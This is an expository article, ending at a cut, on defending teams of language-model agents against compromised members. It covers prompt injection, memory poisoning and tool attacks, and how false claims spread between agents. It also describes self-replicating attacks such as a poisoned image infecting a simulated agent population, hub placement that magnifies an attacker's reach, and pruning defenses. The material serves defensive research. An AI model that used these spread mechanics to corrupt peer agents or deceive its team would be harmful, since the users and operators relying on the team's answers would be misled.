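# Defending teams of language-model agents against malicious or compromised members

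## How language-model agents work in teams and how one bad member spreads harm

A large language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. A language-model agent is a model set up to carry out tasks under a role prompt, a standing instruction such as "review this code for errors". It often has a memory that lasts beyond a single exchange and tools such as a web browser or a database. A multi-agent system is a team of these agents. Developers build teams to divide a large job among specialists or to have several models check one another's answers. Agents in a team read text written by other agents, and language models cannot reliably recognize misleading text. An attacker who controls one agent can therefore corrupt others through its messages, and the team may return a wrong answer or take a harmful action even if most of its members were not compromised at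 the start. Researchers have published various defenses since 2024.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent by what it does: it takes in inputs from its environment, keeps state over several turns, plans and executes sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, a defense that looks for bad agents in the pattern of messages, write agent $i$ as a set of four parts:

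$$C_i = \{\text{Base}_i, \text{Role}_i, \text{Mem}_i, \text{Plugin}_i\}$$

An agent has an underlying model, a role, a memory and tools. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, requires a team to have at least two participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. The participants can all use the same model, so eight copies of one model count as eight agents if they exchange messages. A single agent that drafts, criticizes and revises its own answer still counts as one.

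### A debate among eight agents

Suppose eight agents have to answer a multiple-choice question. The communication graph has one node per agent and an edge from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $i$ receives $j$'s output. A message is one output delivered along one edge. If every agent receives every other agent's output, the graph is complete and has 56 directed edges. In a star, agent 1 exchanges messages with the other seven, which receive messages only from agent 1, so the graph has 14 directed edges.

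The debate runs in rounds. In round 0 each agent answers alone. In every later round each agent receives the question again, together with its neighbors' answers from the round before, and produces a new answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the update as

$$y_{i,t} = D\big(x;\ \{y_{j,t-1} : j \in N(i)\}\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s answer in round $t$, $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose answers $i$ can see (its own included), and $D$ stands for one call to the model. After the last round $T$, an aggregation rule turns the eight answers into one. With a majority vote, the team returns the most frequent answer among $y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{8,T}$.

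Under this rule all agents update at once, so a claim travels one edge per round. In the star, a claim by agent 8 reaches agent 1 in round 1 and the remaining six in round 2. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same scheme. Wang and colleagues instead describe agents that speak in a fixed order and read outputs from the current round, so a claim can cross several edges in one round. They also list other aggregation rules, in which one agent summarizes the discussion or the last speaker's output becomes the answer. Under these rules, an attacker who controls the summarizer or the last speaker does not need a majority.

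Choi and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote over the agents' initial answers, using five agents and seven benchmarks. With the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for the best form of debate, and 76.9% for the vote without debate. They also proved that if each agent simply adds its neighbors' answers to a running tally, its expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. For question answering, then, the messages that an attacker exploits add little beyond what voting provides, so any defense should be compared with a team that votes without exchanging messages. Teams that divide up a job still need to communicate, since the coder needs the planner's plan.

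### Where an attack enters

Attackers usually reach an agent through its input text, its memory or its tools. Prompt injection puts hostile instructions into the text the agent works from, either directly in its prompt or indirectly in a web page, email or document that it opens. Memory poisoning plants false records in the agent's stored conversations or in a database it consults. Chu points out that such a record can change the agent's behavior weeks later, in an unrelated session, with nothing unusual to detect when it is stored or when it takes effect. Tool attacks work through the software the agent calls. The hostile instructions may be in a tool's output or in the description that tells the agent what the tool is for.

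Most experiments on teams start with an attacker already in control of some agents, so they measure what happens next but not how hard it is to gain that control. Wang and colleagues, for example, assigned certain agents to be attackers. For prompt injection, on two of their three question sets, they gave these agents a role prompt to argue for a particular wrong answer. For memory attacks, they put false material into these agents' context.

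Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attacker may start:

- An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page that an agent will read.
- A user-level attacker works through the ordinary user interface.
- A member attacker controls one or more of the agents.
- An infrastructure attacker controls a component that the agents share: the coordinator, the message router, the memory store, or the defense itself.

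An attacker can move between these positions. For example, an outsider who takes over the browsing agent through a poisoned web page gains much of the access a member has. Attackers in the same position can also have different abilities, since one member may be able only to send messages while another can also write to shared memory. Every defense relies on some part of the system being secure, and the attacker's position determines whether that reliance is safe. A detector that reads the message log may catch a hostile member, but it is of little use against someone who can edit the log.

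### Compromised and infected agents

A compromised agent is one whose prompt, memory, tools or model an attacker controls. A malicious agent was hostile from the start, but the difference is small for most defenses. An infected agent is an honest one that has adopted a compromised agent's content and now repeats it.

In the star of eight, suppose the correct answer is B. In round 0, agents 1 to 6 answer B, agent 7 answers C by mistake, and agent 8, which is compromised, argues for D. A vote at this point would give B six votes and C and D one each. Suppose agent 1, the center, accepts agent 8's argument in round 1. In round 2, every other agent hears only from agent 1, which now answers D. If three of agents 2 to 6 follow, D has five of the eight votes, one from agent 8 and four from agents the attacker infected.

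Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, give infection a formal definition. With $V_{\text{atk}}$ for the attacker's agents and a judging function $J$ that returns 1 for a sound output and 0 for one on which the attack has succeeded, the agents infected by round $k$ are

$$I_k = \{v_i \notin V_{\text{atk}} : J(R_i^{(0)}) = 1,\ J(R_i^{(k)}) = 0\}$$

where $R_i^{(k)}$ is agent $i$'s output in round $k$. Put plainly, these are honest agents on which the attack had not succeeded at first and now has. Which agents count depends on how $J$ judges success. If $J$ looks for the attacker's answer, agent 7 becomes infected when it switches from C to D. If $J$ checks only whether the answer is correct, agent 7 never counts, because it was wrong from the start, while an agent that drifts from B to a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the attack does.

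Infection matters because the harm continues after the original attackers are dealt with. Zhou and colleagues let attackers act in one round, then compared a guard that dealt only with the attackers with one that also treated infected agents. When infected agents were left in place, the attack's success by the third round was 11% higher under memory attacks and 30% higher under tool attacks.

An agent that receives a false claim may not adopt it. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, follow one false claim through a team and put each agent in one of four states: it has not received the claim, it has received the claim, it asserts the claim or passes it on as true, or it has explicitly rejected the claim. They assign the states from the message record, so they don't have to guess what a model believes. In their experiment with six copies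 of the 2026 model grok-4.3, on 36 tasks set in fictional worlds, a third of the neighbors that received the claim adopted it. A defense can therefore try to reduce either the number of agents that a false claim reaches or the fraction of those agents that adopt it.

### How far the harm spreads

Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack succeeds. A case may be an agent, a message or a whole run, and the choice affects the ASR. If three of eight agents end up wrong but the vote still returns the right answer, the ASR is 37.5% counted by agents and zero counted by runs. Wang and colleagues define ASR as the proportion of agents that give incorrect or malicious outputs.

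They ran teams without defenses on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, with attackers arguing for a wrong answer. In the star graph, the share of wrong agents changed as follows.

| Model | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 48% | 66% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% | 52% | 56% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 39% | 47% | 49% |
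| GPT-4o | 29% | 30% | 33% | 41% |

In DeepSeek-V3 teams, about a quarter of the agents were wrong before they communicated, and about three quarters were wrong three rounds later. Majority voting did not correct these errors. In the more densely connected graphs, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama teams fell below 50%.

The starting figure includes honest mistakes and may consist entirely of them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the same model in the same graph started at 6.7%. If these teams had eight members, like the ones Wang and colleagues used to train their detector for larger teams, counting even one attacker would have contributed 12.5%. So the attackers were probably left out, and the harm done by the attack is closer to the rise of 50 points than to the final 74%. Debate itself could have caused some of that rise, since it sometimes lowers accuracy with no attacker present.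 But the worst average loss that Choi and colleagues saw, relative to a single agent, was under seven points, though they tested other models.

The task matters too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the share of DeepSeek-V3 agents in the star that answered wrongly stayed below 10% throughout. Perhaps agents are harder to mislead when they can redo a calculation than when they are weighing plausible answers about everyday life. But the attackers on GSM8K were also given a cruder instruction, to contradict whatever the others answered, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

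All five models in the table date from 2024, so the levels are weak evidence about current systems. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), teams carried out harmful tasks at most 3% of the time with GPT-5.4 in any graph, compared with 37% with Qwen3-VL in a star. However, a model that resists harmful requests may not resist a false but plausible argument, and the grok-4.3 result suggests that recent models still pick up false claims from their peers.

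### The first self-spreading attacks

In the debates above, an infected agent repeats a claim because the argument for it was convincing. Two works of 2024 studied content designed to copy itself. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles images as well as text, and let them chat in random pairs. One manipulated image in one agent's memory was enough to infect nearly all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. Their model of the spread borrows from epidemiology. If $c$ is the share of agents carrying the image, $\beta$ the chance that a carrier passes it on in a chat, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, then

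$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c$$

The infection dies out whenever $\beta \le 2\gamma$. The factor of 2 appears because only the half of the agents that ask questions in a given round can infect their partners. This condition gives defenders a precise target, but Gu and colleagues left open how to reach it in practice.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed the same kind of spread with plain text passing from agent to agent. In simulated societies of 10 to 50 agents, infections grew quickly, then leveled off when few healthy agents remained. In a separate test on small working teams, the attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history. GPT-4o ignored the hostile text far more often than the older GPT-3.5 did, but once compromised, it carried out the attacker's instructions more reliably.

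### Where a defense can act

A designer can first limit harm before the run, by deciding which agents may write to which others and which tools each agent holds. These limits work without anyone having to recognize an attacker, but they may also cut off useful messages. During the run, a filter can inspect, rewrite or block a message before the recipient reads it. This can prevent an infection, but it requires checking every message, which means 14 checks per round in the eight-agent star and 56 in the complete graph.

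A defense can also score an agent's behavior after each round and then isolate or replace the agent, but its neighbors may already have read the harmful message. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their method. At the vote, the aggregation rule can give doubtful agents less weight or discard outlying answers. This protects the result when few agents are infected. In the example above, however, D had five of the eight votes, so discarding the outlying answers would have removed the correct ones.

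The remaining place to intervene is memory, where defenders can control what agents may store and later retrieve. These controls matter most for harm that lasts beyond a session. Yang and colleagues stress that containing an attack does not undo it, because the hostile agent's effects may persist after it has gone, in stored records, permissions it passed on, and new agents it started. Recovery involves tracing these effects, revoking the permissions and repairing the records. Researchers have tested recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

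## How the shape of the communication graph limits the spread

In a communication graph, path length determines how many rounds a false claim takes to reach an agent. With more neighbors, a sender can mislead more agents at once, but a recipient can also compare a false answer with more others. A hub, an agent with far more neighbors than the rest, shortens the paths for everyone, including the attacker.

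The table compares five graphs of eight agents and counts each two-way channel as one link. A chain puts the agents in a line, a ring joins the two ends of that line, and a tree places at most two agents directly below each agent.

| Graph | Links | Neighbors per agent | Longest distance | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 7 | 1 or 2 | 7 | 1.88 |
| Ring | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Binary tree | 7 | 1 to 3 | 5 | 2.04 |
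| Star | 7 | 1 (center: 7) | 2 | 2.65 |
| Complete | 28 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The last column comes from the adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $j$ can write to agent $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each extra step eventually multiplies the number of routes through the graph by $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue of $A$. If all agents have the same number of neighbors, $\lambda$ equals that number; otherwise it lies between the average and the maximum. The chain, tree and star have the same number of links, but the star's hub gives it a clearly higher $\lambda$.

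### A contagion model for eight agents

Suppose an honest agent adopts a falsehood from each infected neighbor with probability 0.1 per round, and an infected agent recovers with probability 0.3 per round, for instance because it notices the error. Let $p_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ is infected in round $t$. While infections are rare, the risks from different neighbors roughly add up:

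$$p_i(t+1) \approx 0.7\,p_i(t) + 0.1 \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j(t)$$

Over several rounds, the expected number of infected agents changes by a factor of about $0.7 + 0.1\lambda$ per round, so it grows only if $\lambda$ is above 3. In the complete graph, the infection grows by 40% a round until few healthy agents remain. It shrinks by about 4% a round in the star and by 10% in the ring. Raising the adoption probability from 0.1 to 0.12 would make the infection grow in the star, while in the ring the probability would have to exceed 0.15.

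These factors describe the long run and don't show the effect of where the infection starts. If the star's center is infected first, the expected number of infected agents after one round is 1.4 (0.7 for the center plus 0.1 for each of its seven neighbors), the same as in the complete graph. If an outer agent is infected first, the expected number is 0.8.

Niu and colleagues derive a more general condition for the spread of false claims. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent adopts the claim after receiving it, and let $\tau$ be the expected exposure that an infected agent gives each neighbor before being corrected. The claim takes hold if the "invasion factor"

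$$R = q\,\tau\,\lambda$$

is above 1. In the example $q\tau$ is 0.1/0.3, so $R$ is 2.33 for the complete graph, 0.88 for the star and 0.67 for the ring.

The model omits the attacker. A malicious agent never recovers, so the falsehood cannot die out. If one of the eight agents is a permanent source and the other probabilities are unchanged but treated as continuous rates, about four of the seven honest agents in the complete graph are wrong at any time in the long run. In a star with the attacker at the center, each outer agent is wrong a quarter of the time (0.1/(0.1 + 0.3)), or 1.75 agents on average. Moving the attacker to an outer position cuts this to about 0.8. The average is about 0.7 in the ring and about 0.4 in a chain with the attacker at one end. Below the threshold, the harm stays close to the attacker, and its size depends on the attacker's position.

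The analysis also assumes that each new link adds influence without weakening the existing ones. Niu and colleagues worked out the opposite case, in which every sender splits a fixed amount of influence among its recipients. The invasion factor is then the same for every graph, however dense. The same is true if each recipient splits a fixed amount of attention among the agents it reads. Whether dense graphs are dangerous therefore depends partly on whether an agent that reads seven answers is as easily swayed by any one of them as an agent that reads two.

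### The first experiments

In 2024, Yu and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of communication graphs under attack. They ran teams of six GPT-4o-mini agents for ten rounds and instructed the attackers to defend a wrong answer and rebut anyone who disagreed. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy in the last round on 153 true-or-false factual statements. All teams started at 93% to 95%.

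| Graph | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| Ring | 91.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Binary tree | 92.6% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| "Star" | 92.9% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Complete | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that highly connected teams are more vulnerable. The chain's results fit this conclusion, but the complete graph's do not quite fit. The complete graph has the most links, yet with one attacker it did better than the ring, the tree and the star. With two attackers it lost another 22 points. Dilution by honest messages could explain both results. Each honest agent in the complete graph reads five others, four of which are honest when there is one attacker. A second attacker reduces that to three, and the two attackers can support each other's claims.

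The outer agents in the "star" were probably also linked in a ring. Yu and colleagues list an efficiency score for each graph, the average of one divided by the distance between two agents. A pure star of six agents scores 0.667, but theirs scores 0.833, which matches a star with an outer ring. That graph has 10 of the 15 possible links, so the worst result in the table came from a hub combined with many shortcuts.

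The attacker's position also differed between graphs. It was first in the chain, at the root of the tree and at the center of the star. This seems to favor the chain, where the first agent has only one neighbor. Yu and colleagues tried other positions on common-sense questions. Moving the attacker from the star's center to its edge raised final accuracy from 53.5% to 55.5%, and moving it from first to second in the chain raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.5%. Both changes are small compared with the 12-point gap between the two graphs. Position mattered less here than the contagion model suggests, perhaps because an outer agent in this "star" still had three neighbors, including the hub.

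The choice of model mattered more than the choice of graph. When Yu and colleagues repeated the factual test with Claude 3 Haiku and one attacker, accuracy ended at 28.6% in the chain and 9.4% in the star. The safest graph with Claude 3 Haiku did far worse than the least safe graph with GPT-4o-mini.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) compared working teams rather than abstract graphs. The study made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, either by rewriting its role prompt so that it made subtle errors or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were coding, math, translation and judging texts. Hierarchical systems, in which a higher-level agent weighs the work of others, lost 5.5% of their performance. Flat systems, in which all agents talk to one another, lost 10.5%,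 and linear pipelines lost 23.7%.

The faulty agents' positions explain much of this order. In the pipelines, the faulty agent wrote the code, with little but a tester between it and the final result. In one of the hierarchical systems, it was one of two debaters, so the judge always saw a competing answer. One of the two flat systems had only two agents, so its results are weak evidence about larger flat teams. The tasks may have contributed too. Faults did the most damage in coding, where the average loss was 22.6%. One pipeline and one flat system ran only the coding task, while both hierarchical systems ran all four tasks.

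Huang and colleagues also tested two additions that leave the rest of the structure intact. The "Challenger" is an instruction in every agent's role prompt to question the messages it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages as they pass between agents. Together they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two systems where they were tried, a pipeline and a flat team. But the Inspector has to be trustworthy, because an attacker who controlled it could rewrite every message it handles. The tests also used agents told to make mistakes discreetly, and an agent that argues back when challenged would be a harder test.

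### Links also carry corrections

The main objection to sparse graphs is that they limit the spread of errors but also make it harder for the group to correct them (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, 2025). This argument is conceptual and was not tested experimentally, but Yu and colleagues' results give it some support. On math problems with no attacker, accuracy over ten rounds rose from 86.9% to 89.4% in the complete graph and from 87.0% to 87.6% in the chain. With one attacker, accuracy in the complete graph rose to 89.6% in the third round, then fell to 85.8% by the tenth. Apparently, the agents corrected errors quickly and the attacker's persistence then reversed the gains, so a team with a dense graph might do better to stop early.

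Corrections can also reach the attacker. In the original 2024 version of their study, Yu and colleagues tracked an attacker told to defend social stereotypes. Its accuracy rose from 4.7% to 22.8% in the complete graph but never passed 10.9% in the tree. This effect depends on the attacker being a language model with a hostile prompt, and would not occur if the attacker sent fixed text.

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied honest teams. Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed in the first half of 2025. Each agent gave a true-or-false label and a confidence score, and a formula combined these with its neighbors' labels. In the distributed graphs, the agents repeated this until they agreed or reached ten rounds. With GPT-4o and a high weight on each agent's own view, accuracy rose from 79% with two neighbors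 to 85% with six, while the average time to consensus fell from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. In the centralized graphs, a hub or root agent decided after one round, and accuracy was 82% in the star and 78% in the hierarchy.

The gains from density are uncertain because the standard errors are reported only as below nine points and GPT-3.5 showed no steady improvement. Han and colleagues also warn of "wrong-but-sure" cascades, in which a densely connected group confidently agrees on a false answer. Faster consensus is harmful if the early majority is wrong, and an attacker would try to create such a majority.

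Niu and colleagues turned the conflict between containment and correction into a calculation. On the reliability side, each agent takes a majority vote over its own signal and one from each neighbor, all independent and each correct with probability 0.65. In a network of 32 agents, an agent needs 16 neighbors to be right 90% of the time. On the contagion side, they set the exposure per link at $\tau = 0.12$ and varied the adoption probability $q$:

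- If $q$ is one sixth, no graph lets the false claim take hold, so designers can add as many links as they like.
- If $q$ is one third, graphs in which every agent has between 16 and 24 neighbors are both reliable and safe.
- If $q$ is two thirds, every graph that is dense enough to be reliable also lets the claim spread.

For the middle case, the simulated probability that at least 7 of the 32 agents became infected rose from 4.6% with 16 neighbors to 19.6% with 30. The requirement of 16 neighbors assumes that their signals are independent, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Extra neighbors therefore add less reliability, and the case for dense graphs is weaker than the calculation implies.

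Their experiment with grok-4.3 tested contagion on a real model. On average, the agent that started the false claim directly convinced 0.67 neighbors in a ring, 1.33 in a graph where each agent had four neighbors, and 1.67 in the complete graph. One third of the neighbors adopted the claim in all three graphs, so at this first step spread grew in proportion to the number of neighbors. When the process ran to its end on 12 of the tasks, 20% of the other agents adopted the claim in the ring and 33% in both denser graphs.

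The theory also implies that, for a given minimum number of neighbors, the risk of contagion is lowest when every agent has exactly that number, if such a graph exists. The largest eigenvalue then equals the minimum, which is the lowest value it can take, and every agent still gets the required number of comparisons.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, arrived at the same kind of graph by training a program to design them. They measured resilience to random failures, in which each agent gives a random answer with probability $p$ in each round. With $F(p)$ for the team's accuracy at that failure rate, resilience is

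$$R(G) = \frac{1}{F(0)} \int_0^1 F(p)\,dp$$

so a team that kept its full accuracy at every failure rate would score 1. Measuring this for one team of ten agents on math problems can take hours. They therefore trained a small neural network to predict from the graph and the question whether a team would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 86% of the time. They then used these predictions as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B to write out graphs within a given number of agents and edges. In a final stage, a stronger model rewrote each agent's prompt, using examples in which its neighbors had corrected or misled it.

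On hard math problems, with ten agents and ten links, the resulting teams scored 0.813, compared with 0.785 for the best competing method, which optimized prompts on a random graph. The generated graph gave every agent the same number of neighbors, while competing methods produced hubs or left some agents cut off. Resilience also generally rose with the number of links, contrary to what Yu and colleagues concluded. Much of the difference comes from the type of fault. Random wrong answers rarely agree with one another, and no agent keeps arguing for them, so more links mostly help the team outvote them. An attacker, however, repeats and defends the same wrong answer every round. Zhou, Liu and colleagues did not test attackers, so their result is a guide to reliability more than to security.

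### Attacks on hubs

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates much larger groups playing the naming game, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to pick the same one of two words. To handle thousands of agents, Passaro and colleagues used response probabilities recorded from four language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, instead of calling the models each time. The attack began after a population of 10,000 agents had settled on one word. A committed minority then always used the other word, and the researchers searched for the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs.

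In the network with the most uneven spread of neighbors, the median minority needed was 3% of the population if it occupied the hubs, 16% if it was placed at random and 35% if it occupied the agents with the fewest neighbors. This is largely because agents in this setup interact in proportion to their number of neighbors. The best-connected group averaged about 55 neighbors against 4.4 for the least connected, so its members took part in over twelve times as many exchanges. A team with limited capacity for identity checks and monitoring should therefore cover the hubs first.

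For most of the models in this game, populations on a sparse network were easier to overturn than populations in which any agent could meet any other. This is plausibly because a committed agent with four fixed partners meets them repeatedly, and each partner has few other contacts to draw it back to the majority's word. The sparsest networks also took up to twelve times as long to reach an initial consensus. However, the game has no correct answer, so an agent's only reason to reject the minority's word is that others use a different one. On factual questions, honest agents can also consider whether an answer is correct.

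### When sparser is safer

Sparse graphs have the clearest advantage where harm can't be corrected, as when an attacker reads a secret. In that case, extra links only add risk. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent private personal data and had another try to extract it over ten rounds, in teams of four to six. Complete graphs and stars with an outer ring leaked the most, and chains and trees the least. Leakage also increased when the attacker was closer to the target.

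For false claims, the results depend on how agents use the links. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes chains as prone to error propagation, and the results from Huang and colleagues' pipelines support this, but Yu and colleagues found the chain to be the safest graph. "Chain" refers to two different arrangements here. In a pipeline, messages go one way and each agent builds on the previous one's work, so an early error reaches every later agent. In Yu and colleagues' chain, messages went both ways, and every agent answered the full question independently before reading any other agent's answer. They also scored the average accuracy of all honest agents, so a graph scores well if it keeps most of them away from the attacker. A pipeline is scored only on its final output, which a single bad agent along the way can ruin.

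The number of attackers also matters. Agents in a complete graph can outvote one attacker but fail against two, as the factual test showed, and some filtering rules work only on graphs with enough redundant links to tolerate a known number of bad neighbors. If correction matters and attackers are few, giving each agent the same moderate number of neighbors is a reasonable starting point. Niu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and colleagues in which moderately sparse graphs suppressed errors while still passing on useful information. A designer can instead start from a dense graph and learn which links to remove.

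No ranking of graphs has held across models. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Qwen3-VL teams often carried out harmful tasks in a star, but did so only 20% to 21% of the time in a chain or a complete graph. Llama 70B teams carried them out most often in a complete graph, at 36%, compared with 26% to 35% in the other arrangements. The researchers expected the effects to go in the same direction across test environments, but they did not, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They recommend testing each multi-agent system as a whole, because results for its underlying model are not enough to predict how the team will behave.

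## Pruning links that the team does not need

Researchers first pruned communication graphs to save money. Model providers charge by the token, or word fragment, and agents in a dense graph use many of their tokens reading one another's messages. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) randomly removed links from teams of four GPT-3.5 agents that answered MMLU questions. Removing 10% to 30% of the links raised accuracy by up to 2.8 points. They called the surplus "communication redundancy" and defined a graph as redundant if the same agents do at least as well with some of its links missing. Their method for finding redundant links, AgentPrune, also helped teams that contained a lying agent, so pruning became a candidate defense.

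### How AgentPrune decides what to cut

AgentPrune splits a team's communication into two graphs. The first covers messages within a round, in which agents speak in turn and read the messages of earlier speakers. The second covers messages from one round to the next. Every link from agent $i$ to agent $j$ gets a trainable weight $S_{ij}$, and these weights together form the "mask". In training, the weight acts as the probability that the link exists in a trial run.

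The program draws $M$ graphs at random according to the mask, runs the team on each one and records a score $\phi$, such as whether the answer was correct. It then shifts the mask in the direction

$$\nabla_S\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(G)] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \phi(G_k)\, \nabla_S \log p_S(G_k)$$

where $p_S(G_k)$ is the probability of drawing graph $G_k$. In effect, a link gains weight if the graphs that contain it tend to score well. This needs only the team's final scores, so the method works with commercial models whose internals are closed.

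The training objective also includes a penalty on the rank of the mask. A matrix has low rank if a few patterns account for all its rows, for example if every agent relies on the same few sources. Minimizing rank directly is computationally intractable, so AgentPrune instead minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Zhang, Yue and colleagues expected this penalty to remove malicious messages as well as redundant ones, because earlier work had found low-rank graphs more robust to attack. But that work dealt with attackers who alter a graph's links, whereas a lying agent uses the links it already has. Without the penalty, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on MMLU and by 1.1 on the math set GSM8K. The researchers ran this comparison only on honest teams, so the penalty's contribution to security is unknown.

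Finally, AgentPrune keeps a set percentage of the links with the largest weights and deletes the rest all at once. Training takes up the first round or two of a long conversation. For a set of short questions, it uses the first 5 or 10, and the team answers the rest with the pruned graph. Adding AgentPrune to GPTSwarm, an earlier framework that learns its own link weights at considerable expense, cut the cost of running GSM8K with five GPT-4 agents from $235 to $57 and raised accuracy from 89.7% to 90.6%.

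### The test with a lying agent

To test robustness, Zhang, Yue and colleagues picked one agent at random and gave it a role prompt telling it to answer wrongly, invent a false analysis and mislead the others. On MMLU, this attack lowered the accuracy of a complete graph from 83.1% to 78.4%. With AgentPrune, accuracy was 84.7% without the attack and 83.9% under it, so the drop shrank from 4.7 points to 0.8. AgentPrune also improved two other frameworks, AutoGen and DyLAN, by up to 6.3% under attack. GPTSwarm gained little, probably because its own training had already weakened the harmful links.

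Zhang, Yue and colleagues do not state whether the liar took part in the training runs, which affects how to interpret the result. If it did, graphs that included its links scored worse, so training directly pushed the mask to drop them. If it turned hostile only after the cut, the protection came from the general shape of the pruned graph and would vary with the liar's role. In one pruned MMLU graph, the agent playing a psychologist had no outgoing links, so its lies could not have reached the other agents directly. The "knowledge expert" kept many outgoing links, so its lies would have spread widely.

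### Later pruners

*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to remove agents as well as links. It first trains the within-round weights for accuracy alone and removes from each round the agents whose links have the smallest total weight. An agent may therefore take part in the first round but not the second. It then resets the weights, trains them again with the low-rank penalty and deletes the weakest links. With the small model Llama 3 8B, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 68.7%, compared with 66.5% for AgentPrune and 65.7% for the unpruned team. AgentDropout also used about a fifth fewer prompt tokens than AgentPrune. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not test the method against attacks. The "structure robustness" they report means that it also worked from other starting graphs. *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication* (2025) likewise uses task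 results to select agents and link weights together, on the grounds that irrelevant agents lower accuracy as well as raising costs.

SafeSieve, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSieve*, makes its cuts gradually while the team works. At step $t$ of $T$, the score of a link is

$$E_{ij}(t) = \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\alpha_0\, S^{\text{compat}}_{ij} + \Big[\beta_0 + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_0)\frac{t}{T}\Big]\, C^{\text{hist}}_{ij}(t)$$

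The first term rates how well the two agents' roles fit together, based partly on the similarity of their descriptions and partly on a language model's judgment. The second term is the link's share of all contributions to correct answers so far. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the two terms, which shift from the first to the second as evidence accumulates. SafeSieve also groups the agents into clusters and first cuts low-scoring links between clusters, to avoid breaking up groups that work well together.

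Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested three pruning methods against malicious agents. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell by 1.2 points with SafeSieve, 2.2 with AgentDropout and 4.6 with AgentPrune. Their figures for individual benchmarks are inconsistent (SafeSieve's drop on MMLU is 2.9 points in one place and 1.2 in another), so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the sizes of the drops. SafeSieve usually identified the malicious agents within 30 batches of tasks. Part of the protection came from the role ratings, which gave suspicious agents 0.1 to 0.3 and normal ones 0.7 to 0.9. An attacker with an ordinary-looking role description would avoid that penalty.

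Teams pruned with *M³Prune* (2026), which is designed for teams that retrieve both text and images, also held up better under two attacks than teams with fixed graphs. But a fixed graph is a weak comparison, because any cut removes some of an attacker's links by chance. Neither the AgentPrune test nor the SafeSieve test included a random cut of the same size.

Comparing pruners with random cuts matters on honest teams. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five pruners on identical teams of six agents, using small open models, four benchmarks and five starting graphs. AgentPrune raised average accuracy by 0.70 points, and random cuts of the same size raised it by 0.52. AgentDropout raised it by 0.53 points, and its random counterpart by 0.67. Repeated runs on MMLU typically varied by 0.6 to 2.1 points, so these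 differences are within the noise. AgentPrune also used about 1,900 more prompt tokens per question, because it adds a final agent that reads the output of all the others. Of the five pruners, only DAGP had a clear average advantage over random cuts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not test any attacks. An agent that always lies would give a pruning method a much stronger signal than the small differences between honest agents do. Still, if a mask trained on an honest team is barely better than chance at finding useless links, there is little reason to expect it to find dangerous ones.

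### Why a useful link can still be dangerous

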